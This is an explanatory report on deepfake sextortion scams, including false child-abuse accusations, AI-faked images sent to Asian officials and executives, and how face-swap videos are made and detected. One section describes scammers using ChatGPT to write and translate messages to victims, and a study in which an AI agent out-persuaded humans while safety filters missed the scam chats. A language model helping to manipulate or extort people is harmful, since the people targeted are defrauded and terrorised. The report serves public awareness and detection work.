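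The Delhi case closely resembles the scam described in the June 2026 warning, as both involve a call, a recording and a supposed child. The police didn't say the woman's image had been altered, and the man apparently had only the caller's word for her age. A police official quoted by The Week said the group routinely claimed that the clips showed a minor.

### Why men pay

A man facing ordinary sextortion can estimate the damage. His wife may leave him or his colleagues may laugh at him, and some men decide they can live with that. The accusation about a child adds the threat of prison and a place on a sex-offender register, and few people know how likely those are. A 29-year-old in Tennessee, whose only previous trouble with the law was a speeding ticket, told Beiser he had planned to kill himself if the police came. A Delaware man wrote to his mother before his death in 2016 that the profile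 had given an age of 22, that the parents said 15, and that he couldn't go to prison.

Servicemen also paid because they were "fearful they might lose their careers", NCIS said in a statement quoted by VOA. Rhett DeHart, one of the prosecutors, told Beiser that the inmates chose military men because they could threaten to get them thrown out of the military. Segal's "people with something to lose" are vulnerable in the same way.

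The accusation also makes paying look more reasonable. A supposed father who angrily asks for money to cover a damaged phone and a therapist's bill seems to want compensation, and a man who feels guilty may think he owes it. Doug Fodeman, a Massachusetts teacher who runs a website about scams, had heard from more than 800 men with such stories since late 2016. In some, the supposed parents later said that the girl had tried to kill herself and needed expensive treatment. At least one man paid about $1,000 towards her supposed funeral.

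A victim of ordinary blackmail can go to the police as a victim. If the blackmailer claims a child was involved, the victim may think that going to the police would mean turning himself in. If someone posing as a detective has already called him, he may also think the police have decided he is guilty.

Some men do overcome their reluctance to report the extortion to the police. In August 2023 another South Carolina inmate, Glenn Boyd, posed as an 18-year-old woman on a dating app. Two days later he told a 22-year-old man in Michigan that she was 15, then posed as her grandparents to threaten him. Boyd had already publicly called the man a paedophile on Facebook by the time he went to the police. The man reported the extortion and killed himself on the same day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *South Carolina Man Sentenced to More Than 20 Years in Prison* (2025).

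Innocence was hard to prove in the American cases because the girl didn't exist and had no birth certificate that could clear the men. The pictures showed real women, but the men couldn't identify them and so couldn't rule out that the "father" was right. Johns began to doubt his memory of a very short conversation.

Scammers can make this accusation with little evidence. From early 2021, fraudsters in France sent emails in the name of police officers, judges or Europol, the European Union's police agency, accusing the recipient of viewing child sexual abuse material and demanding a "fine". They hadn't chatted with the recipient beforehand and had no recording. *Les fausses accusations d'Europol* (2023), by the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir, reproduces a version from May 2023 that threatened five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, but offered to close the file for €9,540. The attached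 document didn't name the person it accused.

Police in France and Belgium arrested 19 people and estimated that the scam had taken at least €3.5 million. The victims were men of about 60 on average, and they lost between under €5,000 and €200,000 each, according to The Citizen's *Victims stung for millions in French child porn scam*. One man paid €5,978, received a second demand for €7,480 and killed himself. Police thought that six other deaths might also have been suicides. The French police had expected to find one central organisation but found several small, unconnected teams, much as ThePrint did in Mewat. The emails continued, and in December 2025 UFC-Que Choisir's *Les réflexions de Léa la convocation de l'IRCGN* (2025) warned of a new one with a 48-hour deadline.

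Presumably most people who got such an email deleted it. The scam could still make money because emails cost almost nothing to send and a few recipients paid a great deal. Victims' accounts come mainly from men who sought help or whose deaths led to an investigation, so they show that fear of prison can be overwhelming, but not how often men pay because of that fear rather than shame.

### What the altered video adds

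In all these cases the blackmailers could only assert the girl's age, and they had to choose one that fitted what the man had seen. The supposed girl was 15 in the Michigan case, 16 in the Beit She'an case and 17 in Johns's. Nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a photograph, so the picture couldn't disprove the claim. It would have sounded absurd to say that an obviously grown woman was 12, but a blackmailer with an altered video can say so and appear to prove it.

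That makes the accusation worse and takes away the usual excuse. The Delaware man could say that the profile listed the girl's age as 22, but a man who appears to be watching a 12-year-old can't credibly tell anyone who has seen only the clip that she looked like an adult. The blackmailers also skip the days of texting that the inmates needed, because the target doesn't have to believe in a particular girl or meet her father.

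The altered video may be less convincing than a plain lie in one respect. The servicemen couldn't know how old the woman in the pictures was, whereas The Jerusalem Post's account implies that Segal's target has just seen an adult on the call. If he stays calm, he knows that the clip is false. But his wife, his employer and the police weren't on the call, and he has to imagine what they would think if they saw the clip.

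## AI-made compromising images used against officials and executives

Segal's blackmailers alter a picture to make a man look guilty. Others had been doing that since at least 2023, though they nearly always altered pictures of the victim. In April 2023, the FBI began to see more sextortion victims reporting fake images or videos of themselves. The blackmailers made these from material they found on social media, requested from the victims, or captured during video chats. They then demanded money, gift cards, or real sexual images.

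The FBI's notice that June gave no figures and addressed the general public, including children. Over the next three years, blackmailers in East and Southeast Asia sent similar fakes to ministers, legislators, professors and company heads, whose photos and work addresses anyone could look up.

Hong Kong residents were receiving an early version of the scam by September 2023. The Star's *Blackmailers using doctored indecent images and threatening to circulate them online* (2023) reports a police warning about emails whose senders claimed to have put the recipient under surveillance and found something serious. Nearly identical pictures had already appeared in mainland China and Taiwan. According to Macau Daily Times, Macau's security secretary, Wong Sio Chak, recalled similar blackmail attempts from more than a decade earlier and thought that only the AI was new.

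### Letters and emails to politicians

In Singapore, the fakes first came by post in March and April 2024, when people received letters at work containing a photograph of a couple in bed or in a similar situation, with the recipient's face added. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Mails* (2024), the letters told recipients to write to an email address, and those who did received a demand for money. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan and at least two other members of parliament were among the recipients. A lawmaker described the pictures as low-quality and black-and-white, according to the headline of CNA's *MPs’ Extortion Plot* (2024).

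The police had more than 70 reports by 19 April and more than 170 by the end of a two-week operation. The only loss they mentioned was S$20,000 (about US$15,000), paid by a 50-year-old. Mothership (2024) reports that the police had recovered at least S$115,000, some of it linked to other scams, and were investigating 12 people suspected of supplying bank accounts and SIM cards to syndicates overseas. As in India, the police had reached suspected account suppliers but not the blackmailers. One of the 12, a 23-year-old woman, was to be charged with helping someone gain unauthorised access to computer material.

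The next wave of images came by email, with demands for money. Hong Kong legislators received the emails on 23 November 2024 from a supposed private investigator. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police investigate emails containing fake images of lawmakers* quotes him as saying he "only wants money, not trouble". Three days later, the emails began to reach Singapore's government. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) counts over 100 recipients in more than 30 agencies. The sender wanted 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, and attached what he said was a screenshot from a compromising video. Everyone got the same text and picture, except for the face, which seemed to come from LinkedIn or another public source. *In Singapore, political office-holders, gov’t agencies among over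 100 victims of blackmail* (Chiu and Lim, 2024) reports that the recipients included five cabinet ministers.

Local councillors in South Korea were getting much the same email that month. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the Next Target?*, the sender also asked for about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and used official portraits from council websites. Thirty councillors had reported the emails, and police were investigating whether one organisation was behind the Korean cases. The matching amount suggests one group or a template shared by several. City University of Hong Kong's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2025) lists professors and civil servants among the targets too, and warns that the emails came from hacked accounts, which made them look legitimate.

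Hardly anyone seems to have paid. The Hong Kong government described the pictures as crudely altered and knew of more than a hundred victims but no losses. Singapore's ministry reported no losses either, though its report came only two days after the first emails arrived.

The price had doubled by September 2025, when Malaysian politicians began to receive demands for 100,000 USDT. Wong Chen, the member of parliament for Subang, was the first to go to the police. The sender had given him three days to pay and threatened to release a lewd fake video with his face on social media. Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received* (2025) names a senator, a state assemblyman and another member of parliament who also filed reports. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, confirmed that he had also received the email, according to The Vibes' *Govt vows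 firm action over AI-generated blackmail emails sent to nine lawmakers* (2025). Focus Malaysia's *PDRM probes AI-generated porn threats against 10 politicians* puts the number of targets at ten, so even among politicians, fewer than half had filed a report by then.

The emails were nearly identical, as were the screenshots. MustShareNews' *10 Malaysian politicians targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K* reports that the New Straits Times printed several of them together and that Wong called the attempt "lazy and unprofessional". Politicians are poor targets for a mass mailing like this because they know one another and have easy access to the press. A minister who can show that the same video was used against nine colleagues has little left to explain.

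The method is still in use. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Harrassment Emails Involving Digitally Modified Images* (2026) describes at least three cases since March 2026. The senders again wrote to work addresses, but they threatened to publish the pictures unless the victim replied, much as the letter writers had two years earlier.

### The campaign against Vietnamese executives

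In Vietnam, some targets paid. In early 2024, police in Ho Chi Minh City broke up a group that had made sexual videos of entrepreneurs and celebrities from their social media pictures. One businessman gave the group 500 million dong, about $20,000, and then received more threats, according to China Daily. The Đắk Glong district government's January 2025 notice, *Thủ đoạn cắt ghép hình ảnh cá nhân vào clip “nhạy cảm”*, describes the usual victims as men with money and social standing, some of them heads of public agencies or companies. Segal later described his scheme's targets in similar terms.

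A much larger campaign became public in April 2025. The Frank on Fraud blog post *Inside The $8 Million Deepfake AI Extortion Scheme* says the blackmailers targeted over 1,000 executives, demanded $80,000 in cryptocurrency and collected more than $8 million. It traces the scheme to scam compounds in Cambodia. These are guarded sites where criminal groups house large numbers of workers, many of them trafficked, and make them defraud people online.

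Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security said on 25 April that businesspeople and officials had received fabricated sexual images from someone claiming to be a private investigator hired to watch them, VietNamNet reported. He demanded 80,000 USDT within three days and threatened otherwise to publish the pictures online, paste them up around the victim's home and workplace, and report the victim to his superiors. Some threats came by phone or social media, but members of the group also entered Vietnam to deliver letters by hand. A letter at the front door is more frightening than an email because it shows that the blackmailer knows where the victim lives and can get there.

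The ministry's figure of about 200 billion dong ($8 million) would equal 100 full payments of $80,000. The true number was probably lower, because the figure covers everything the network did, including dating scams, courier fraud and calls from fake police and tax officials. For the same reason, the "nearly 1,000 victims" in the ministry's account can't all have been executives with doctored pictures. Some victims may have negotiated smaller payments, so more than 100 people could have paid something. The ministry's totals don't show how many people received the images or how much the images alone brought in.

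The link to Cambodia is well supported but narrower than the blog suggests. According to the ministry, the blackmailers made the images in China, near the Vietnamese border, and sent many of the threats from there using Vietnamese SIM cards. The network's leaders were in Cambodia. It also housed Vietnamese people there whose bank accounts it rented, and it passed the money through a series of accounts before converting it to cryptocurrency. Chinese authorities detained nine people, and Vietnamese police helped arrest three more in April. (The blog places the nine arrests near Ho Chi Minh City.)

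Another Vietnamese case, from July 2025, suggests that real intimate pictures can bring in much more. The victims were also officials, businesspeople and other prominent people, but this gang, based in the Cambodian border city of Bavet, got them to send the pictures by posing as attractive women. Separate teams found the targets, won their trust, edited the pictures, made the threats and laundered the money. Tuoi Tre News reports that more than 100 people worked in the gang's building and that eleven of its accounts had taken in about $11.5 million. Police in Quang Tri province charged 25 suspects with extortion.

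The comparison is imperfect because the Bavet gang also put far more work into each victim, but it suggests why a blackmailer might still seek real material when he could make a fake from a photograph. VietnamPlus' *Quang Tri police uncover transnational extortion ring exploiting sensitive content* reports that many victims paid and told nobody. Some of the recipients in Singapore and Hong Kong may have done the same, so the official reports of no losses show only that no one had admitted to paying.

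### When a public photograph is enough

The Bavet gang had to deceive its victims before it could threaten them, but the senders of the Singapore emails could threaten people who had done nothing except appear on a website. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024) sensibly advises people never to share provocative pictures of themselves, but this would not have helped these victims, since ministers and company directors can't easily keep their faces off the internet.

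Paying a blackmailer also makes less sense when the image is fake, because even if he deletes it, he can make another from the same public photograph. A blackmailer with a stolen picture can at least promise to delete the only copy, and some victims believe him.

The lack of earlier contact also makes the blackmailer harder to catch, according to *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the traces an offender leaves with and without generative AI in four kinds of image-based sexual abuse, including sextortion. It presents no new data.

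In one example of ordinary sextortion, Eve meets Alice on a dating site, moves the conversation to a messaging app, exchanges intimate pictures with her and then demands money. Eve has to keep up an act throughout and may reveal something about herself. She also has to register on at least two platforms, which store different details about her that investigators can combine. If Eve instead uses AI to make the pictures from Alice's social media photographs, she avoids these steps and their risks, and can make the threat in her first message.

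AI does create some new evidence. The service that made the picture may have records of the upload and the payment, and the offender's phone may contain the software and the original photograph. But the police can't search the phone or ask for the right records until they have a suspect, so this evidence is more useful for proving a case than for finding the culprit. Wyss and colleagues don't expect AI to change how blackmailers collect money. That fits the cases here, in which the Singapore police found people who had supplied bank accounts and SIM cards, and much of what the Vietnamese police uncovered was a network for moving money.

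By this reasoning, Segal's blackmailers take a greater risk than someone who only sends emails. They have to call the target, which leaves a phone number or account name and a record of when they called. These traces may fail to identify the caller, as they often did in Mewat, where the SIM cards were in other people's names. A single unexpected call still leaves much less evidence than several weeks of courtship.

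### How language models help with the conversations

Once a victim answers, blackmailers have to threaten him, haggle and explain how to pay, often in a language they speak badly. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help with this. The most detailed evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different crime called romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks and then steer him into a fake investment.

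Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from crime groups in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and took notes instead of recording the interviews for safety. They interviewed only people who were physically safe, so most of the low-level workers had probably already left the groups.

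Insiders helped the researchers map one division of roughly 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of its staff found targets and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers had it polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, or draft replies to victims' messages. Short video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer groups were testing ways for one worker to answer several victims at once.

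Nobody described a scam in which a model handled everything from the first message to the payment. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper, though that may have changed since. They also said that the last stage, when the victim hesitates and the scammer has to improvise, was so important that only the most skilled staff should handle it. Sextortion consists mostly of that stage, so a blackmailer who thought the same way would use a model to translate and polish his messages but would do the bargaining himself.

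He might be underrating the model. The researchers ran a trial in which 22 volunteers each texted with two partners for a week, believing that both were human. One was an AI agent built on models from 2024 and early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

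The trial has several weaknesses. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were less practised than people who do this all day under threat of violence. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the AI's app. More importantly for sextortion, the trial measured whether people will do a small favour for someone they like. Blackmailers rely on fear, and the trial didn't test how well a model can frighten people.

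The team also tested three automatic content filters on invented conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which rely on urgent threats, but the other two filters missed them. None of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting, which reads like friendly chat. Blackmail messages are more like tax scams than romance-baiting, so a filter like Llama Guard 3 might catch some of them, but the researchers didn't test any blackmail messages.

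*The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) lists sextortion among the scams that rely on long text exchanges and that language models could help run. This is a reasonable inference from how the scam works, but not evidence that sextortion gangs already use the models this way. The emails to the politicians suggest that at least some blackmailers don't, since a model could easily have written a different email for each recipient.

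### Whose picture is false

The emailed fakes put the victim's face on someone else's body. People close to him may notice that the body isn't his, and colleagues who have received the same picture can compare their copies, as happened in Malaysia.

Neither defence works well against the recording Segal described, in which the man's half is genuine. His family can't spot a false face on a woman they have never seen. Other men may have received similar clips, but no one can compare the clips unless the men come forward, and few people would volunteer that they had been accused of watching a child.

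This advantage takes the blackmailers extra work. Anyone with a list of email addresses can send the same fake to a hundred officials in an afternoon, whereas Segal's group has to get each man to answer a call and look at the screen. That effort makes more sense if a recording persuades far more men to pay than an emailed fake does. The money the Bavet gang made suggests that it might, though the gang's victims had sent intimate pictures of themselves, which Segal's targets have not.

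Frank on Fraud's post on the Vietnamese campaign predicted that the scheme would soon reach the United States. By June 2026 Segal was describing attempts on Americans, but his warning doesn't show that the prediction came true. He blamed criminals in the Middle East, and their method differs from the Vietnamese campaign's in both the call and the accusation.

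## How software changes a face in a recording, and how the change can be shown

The blackmailers who wrote to politicians in Singapore only had to fit a face into a still picture. Segal's blackmailers have to change a moving face, and 30 seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 900 slightly different pictures of it. Software can do this because it handles a face's identity separately from its expression and movement.

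### How face replacement works

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of face swapping as transferring one person's identity onto footage of another while preserving the pose, expression, lighting and background. For example, a film studio might want to put the lead actor's face on a stunt double. If the double turns her head, squints and walks into shadow, the actor's face must appear at the same angle, with the same squint and in the same shadow. There may be no photograph of the actor like that, so the software has to generate a new image of the face.

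Face replacement changes a person's identity but keeps the movements of the head, eyes and mouth. Film dubbing can use a related technique, lip synchronisation, which *BabelFake* (2026) defines as changing the mouth to match new speech without changing the speaker's identity.

The original deepfakes of 2017 used two kinds of neural network. An encoder reduces a picture of a face to a small set of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds a face from them. The double and the actor share one encoder, but each has a separate decoder. Because the encoder has to work for both people, its numbers mostly describe what both faces do, such as turning or smiling, while each decoder learns what one person looks like. The actor's decoder can then turn the numbers from the double's face into the actor's face with the double's expression. Developers had to retrain this system for every pair of people. Many later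 methods avoid this by using a face-recognition network to describe identity.

Diffusion models, which are newer, learn to remove random noise from pictures a little at a time, until they can produce a new picture from pure noise. Some of these methods blank out the face in the frame. The model then fills in the blank area, guided by a description of the new person and of the original pose and expression, without changing the surroundings. Li and colleagues rate diffusion methods best at realism and preserving identity.

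A generated face has to match the rest of the image, so in each frame many systems correct its colour and blend its edges into the surrounding skin and hair.

Segal's account does not make clear whether the blackmailers replace the woman's face with another person's or make her own face look younger. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) treats these as different kinds of change, because ageing or de-ageing a face alters a feature of the person without replacing her. The man would be threatened with much the same clip either way, but if the face came from a photograph of a real child, that child is also a victim.

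There is also some doubt about how much of the woman they change. The Jerusalem Post paraphrases Segal as saying that they manipulate only her face, but quotes him as saying that they "change the figure of the woman". He may just have meant her appearance.

### What stays genuine and what can look wrong

Face replacement largely keeps the original hairstyle, head shape and outline of the face, according to *DirectSwap* (2025). This causes little trouble if a stunt double resembles the actor, but in Segal's scheme a child's face would appear on an adult's head, neck and shoulders. That mismatch may be the most useful flaw for the accused man, because the dispute is about the age of the person on the screen.

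Other flaws show that somebody altered the video, but not how old the woman is. The face may be a slightly different colour from the neck. It may also flicker, because many methods process each frame separately. *VFace* (2026) attributes unstable results in video to this processing, and newer methods try to keep the face consistent from one frame to the next.

A hand or a lock of hair in front of the face causes a different problem, since the software has to determine which parts of the picture to replace. Mistakes can smear an edge or make a finger briefly disappear. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025), which describes a system intended for film production, lists covered faces, extreme angles and closed eyes as situations where its method can lose important features of the new face.

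Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan write that face replacement often leaves faulty edges and inconsistent lighting, which trained observers can easily detect. That seems too optimistic for a clip on a phone. In *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged 22 short videos, 12 of them AI-manipulated. The undergraduates were right 55% of the time and the specialists 52%. An examiner with a good copy and time to go through it frame by frame should do better, because the researchers had deliberately degraded the clips and most of the fakes in the collection they drew on weren't face replacements. But it would be unwise to expect a victim's wife to notice these flaws.

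### Whether a changed face looks more real than a generated scene

Segal said that changing only the face makes a video more realistic than generating the whole scene with AI. *FakeParts* (2025) offers some support. In its study of more than 60 people, viewers were worse at spotting genuine videos that AI had partly changed than videos that were entirely AI-generated. The paper puts the drop in detection at 30% in one place and over 40% in another. The partial changes were of several kinds, including altering only a portion of the video's running time, so the result isn't specific to faces.

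A more recent test appears to contradict Segal. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second silent clips of people speaking. They recognised 52.6% of the fully generated videos as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two collections that consist mainly of manipulated faces.

But those two collections also contain fakes of another kind, in which software animates a person's face or makes the lips follow new speech. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Celeb-DF++*, list the eight methods in the first collection that actually replace one face with another. Adding up the volunteers' answers for those eight, and separating the generated videos by how they were made, gives a different picture:

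| Kind of video | Answers collected | Share judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Face replacement, eight methods | 394 | 59% |
| Other manipulated faces in the same collection | 758 | 83% |
| Whole scene generated from a written description | 803 | 58% |
| Whole scene generated from a genuine first frame | 348 | 35% |
| Genuine video, all three collections | 3,453 | 25% |

People recognised replaced faces as fake about as often as scenes generated from text. They did much worse with scenes that the software had continued from a real picture. They called 25% of the clips from one such generator fake, but also 24% of the matching genuine videos, so they were probably guessing.

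Volunteers caught between 42% and 80% of the fakes, depending on which of the eight face-replacement methods was used. Those methods date from 2023 or earlier, whereas the scene generators came out in 2025 and 2026, so the comparison may underrate face replacement. The collection also uses celebrities, whose faces viewers may know, unlike the face of the woman on the man's screen.

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found almost the reverse for generated scenes. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips generated from a picture as fake, but only 43% of those generated from text. The clips showed historical scenes, film and media content, and nature. How real a fake looks seems to depend heavily on the software and subject, and these studies don't support a rule that changing less of the picture makes it more convincing.

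Segal may still be right about this scam, though more because the man has just been on the call than because of picture quality. A clip that keeps the room, the movements and the timing of his own reactions will match what he remembers, apart from one face. A newly generated scene would probably differ in ways he would notice. Segal also claims that targets respond more strongly to the face-only version, but that would need different evidence, because these experiments all measured whether viewers could spot a fake and none measured fear.

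### Live fakes and the Cyber Directorate's warning

Software that alters a face during a call has to finish each frame almost as soon as the camera produces it. It can't go back and correct a bad frame, and it has to handle whatever the person does next. Someone who alters a recording can use slower software, check the result and send only the best few seconds. The freely available scene generators that Shykula and colleagues used took between 3 and 33 minutes to produce each clip, which is too slow for a live call but fast enough for a blackmailer who has a day to prepare a video.

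Israel's National Cyber Directorate has focused on fraud in which the fake face imitates someone the victim trusts. In September 2025 Ynetnews described a report in which the Directorate's Biometric Identification Unit warned that live deepfake calls had gone from an experiment to a widely used weapon. The unit's head, Naama Ben-Tzvi, said anyone on a video call with a psychologist, lawyer or mortgage adviser should be aware that the person might be an impostor. Criminals may also join a meeting through a stolen link, or log in under a real participant's name and photograph.

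The article's best-known example is apparently the fraud that Cyvore also discussed. The victim was the British engineering company Arup, and the finance officer who made the transfers knew the executives the fakes impersonated.

The Directorate recommends asking people on a call to show a particular physical object, and using software that analyses facial movement or checks identity. It also tells the public to look for frozen expressions, unfocused eyes, speech that doesn't match the lips, and delayed answers. These are sensible precautions against someone impersonating an executive, but it is less clear how often they are needed, because the 250 reports the Directorate received in a year covered deepfake videos in general. Some deepfake frauds don't involve a call. For example, Israel National News reported an official warning about clips in which the country's chief rabbi, David Yosef,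 seemed to recommend a medical product.

### The October 2026 experiment

Asking a caller to do something unexpected is an established check that many companies use to verify identity online. Ynetnews reports that, to open bank accounts, criminals have responded with fake videos of real people blinking, turning their heads or reciting sentences. A live face replacement can also follow instructions, because the real person behind it hears the request and moves. So the check has to cover both whether the caller obeys and whether the picture shows damage as he moves.

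*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking people to perform actions on camera helps to reveal a replaced face. Six volunteers each took part in six video sessions with their own face and twelve in which one of two live face-replacement programs put another face over it. This gave 36 genuine sessions and 72 fake ones, with 24 borrowed identities. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand. A detector that hadn't been trained on either program scored the video throughout.

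The researchers report most results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector will rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and averaged 0.988 across the actions. The complete system, which also checked that people followed instructions, let through 2.8% of the fake sessions (two of them) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine ones (four).

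Turning the head seemed to make both programs easier to detect, although with six people the improvement could have been chance. Changing expression made no clear difference. Covering the face made one program harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. That program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face, which may explain the result, but the researchers didn't test it with the feature turned off. Advice to ask a caller to wave a hand in front of his face may therefore be out of date.

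A typical volunteer also took about a second longer to meet the system's requirements when using a false face, partly because the software delayed the picture. Timing alone gave an AUC of 0.732, which is too weak to rely on.

The experiment is small, and its participants all came from one broad ethnic group. It also used a computer to judge the picture, so it doesn't show that an ordinary person watching a phone would notice the same faults.

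Even a perfect check of this kind would not protect the target of Segal's scheme, because the recording is altered after the call. If the woman is there live, she could turn her head whenever he asked. If the callers are playing an old clip, she won't respond, which would tell him something is wrong. But by then they have already recorded him, and the longer he tests her, the more footage they get.

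### Comparing the altered clip with its source

The strongest proof would be the original video. If the callers played a pre-recorded clip, as the Mewat gangs did, a copy may exist on a website or on a suspect's phone. The phone might also hold the unaltered recording of the call.

An examiner could line up the two versions by their movements and compare them frame by frame. Face replacement leaves the surroundings alone, so the room, the body and the timing of every gesture should match, but the face should differ. Recording and compression will have introduced small differences everywhere, but a large and consistent difference confined to the face would be very hard to explain innocently.

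This comparison would also provide evidence against the accusation, since it would show the adult who was originally on the screen. If the clip came from a commercial site, someone there might be able to confirm her identity and age. A detection program can at best indicate that a face looks artificial, without showing the original face.

If the woman was a live accomplice, there may be no earlier clip to find, and the only unaltered version may be the blackmailers' own recording. Other victims could help if they came forward. If two men had received clips showing the same woman's body with different faces, or the same child's face on different bodies, they would have good evidence that both clips were false. The police, or an examiner working with them, would have to handle the clips, because in some legal systems even an altered clip counts as child sexual abuse material.

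### What detection software can find

Without the source, an examiner has to look for traces left by the alteration. Generated pictures often contain faint patterns that a camera doesn't produce, and a replaced face may have different noise from the skin around it. Detectors are trained on examples to recognize such patterns. Some analyze single frames, and others check for unnatural changes over time.

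Detectors designed for manipulated faces work fairly well on the kind of fake they were trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine of them on the *Celeb-DF++* collection, which includes face replacement, and measured the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags genuine videos. The error rates ranged from 12.3% to 32.1% on this collection, and from 35.9% to 55.7% on fully generated scenes. Blackmailers who change only a face may therefore fool people more easily but be detected by software more often, although these detectors were trained on manipulated faces and would naturally do better on them.

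Deepfakes in real cases are usually harder to detect than those in test collections. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. Freely available detectors lost about half their AUC on these, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

*Detecting Localized Deepfake Manipulations Using Action Unit-Guided Video Representations* (2025) describes a detector that comes closer to Segal's case. It looks for small changes to a face, including changes of age, in otherwise genuine video. Its confidence fell when the person faced sideways or something covered the face, which is also when a replacement is most likely to go wrong.

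### What messaging apps do to the evidence

When someone sends a video through a messaging app, the app usually compresses it again to make the file smaller. This discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice but that contains much of what detectors look for.

For their November 2026 test of this problem, Liu, Luan and colleagues collected 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-manipulated. They simulated reposting each video between one and 20 times through WhatsApp, TikTok, Instagram and three other services, using compression settings taken from real uploads. They then measured how many fakes each of 18 detectors caught when limited to flagging 1% of the genuine videos. The best detector caught 14.1% of the fakes, the next best 11.4%, and none of the others more than 4%.

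The best detector had an AUC of 0.98 on an older collection and 0.93 on the new videos before compression. After five rounds of compression, its results were close to guessing. Another detector's AUC stayed near 0.69 whatever the researchers did to the videos, which was too low to be reliable. At its normal setting, that detector flagged 44% of genuine videos as fake.

Ordinary phone cameras caused many of these false alarms. When a genuine video showed effects such as repeated refocusing or grain in poor light, that detector's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher than for other genuine videos. This could be a particular problem with a recorded call, because half of the picture is real footage from the man's own camera. If the software wrongly flagged his half as fake, an examiner would have trouble convincing anyone that the woman's half was fake.

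These figures probably understate somewhat how well an examiner could detect a fake in a blackmail case. The test's fakes were mostly generated or extended scenes rather than replaced faces, and a clip that the blackmailers send directly may have gone through an app only once since they altered it. The damage builds up over the first few passes through an app, so an examiner should work from the victim's phone rather than a forwarded copy. But the call had already compressed the woman's picture before anyone altered it, and the test didn't reproduce that.

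Better training can recover some of the loss. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes a way to imitate a social network's compression from a small number of uploaded videos. Detectors trained on these imitations did about as well as detectors trained on real shared videos. An examiner would still want to know whether anyone had tested the detector on the app and the type of alteration in question.

A detector's positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. At its normal setting, the detector that did best under the 1% limit flagged 11.9% of the fakes and only 0.5% of the genuine videos, so a fake was more than 20 times as likely to be flagged. A positive result would therefore really help the accused man. But the detector also passed 88% of the fakes, along with nearly all the genuine videos, so a negative result would be almost no help in judging whether his clip was real.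 His employer or a police officer might still wrongly take "no manipulation detected" as proof that the clip was real.

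## How well the evidence supports the warning

No video from the scheme Segal described is publicly available for examiners to test, so the warning depends on one interview. Segal said that some of the scheme was already happening, such as calls to wealthy men by a Middle Eastern group. The group's earnings and its move into Israel were forecasts, which may be reasonable even if they haven't come true.

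### The Middle Eastern group

The Jerusalem Post attributes the scheme to "Middle Eastern criminal networks" but doesn't name a group, a country, a phone number or a payment account. Segal may know more than he told the newspaper. According to The Jewish Chronicle, he spent seven years at Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. But even a phone number from the region would prove little, since the Indian gangs called from SIM cards registered in strangers' names.

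Tracing blackmailers to a country usually takes records that only companies and governments hold, and Segal mentioned no such records. In one sextortion case, for example, the U.S. Department of Justice credited Meta with information that helped identify the offenders, and authorities in Côte d'Ivoire investigated and arrested them.

The claim is still plausible, because the groups from Beit She'an and the Haifa area, which allegedly accused men of pursuing underage girls, were in the Middle East. But gangs in India, Cambodia and West Africa also have the relevant experience. In an earlier interview with The Jerusalem Post, Segal named Iran, Russia and North Korea as the most organised sources of cyberattacks, but he was talking about the theft of money, passwords and data rather than sexual blackmail.

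He also told the newspaper in June that he thought the group had "invested a lot of money" in the scam. He seems to have inferred this from the method, but the earlier cases don't support it, because teams of two to four people in Mewat ran most of the same steps from their homes. Making calls on the scale Segal imagined would cost more, whether the group hired callers or automated the work.

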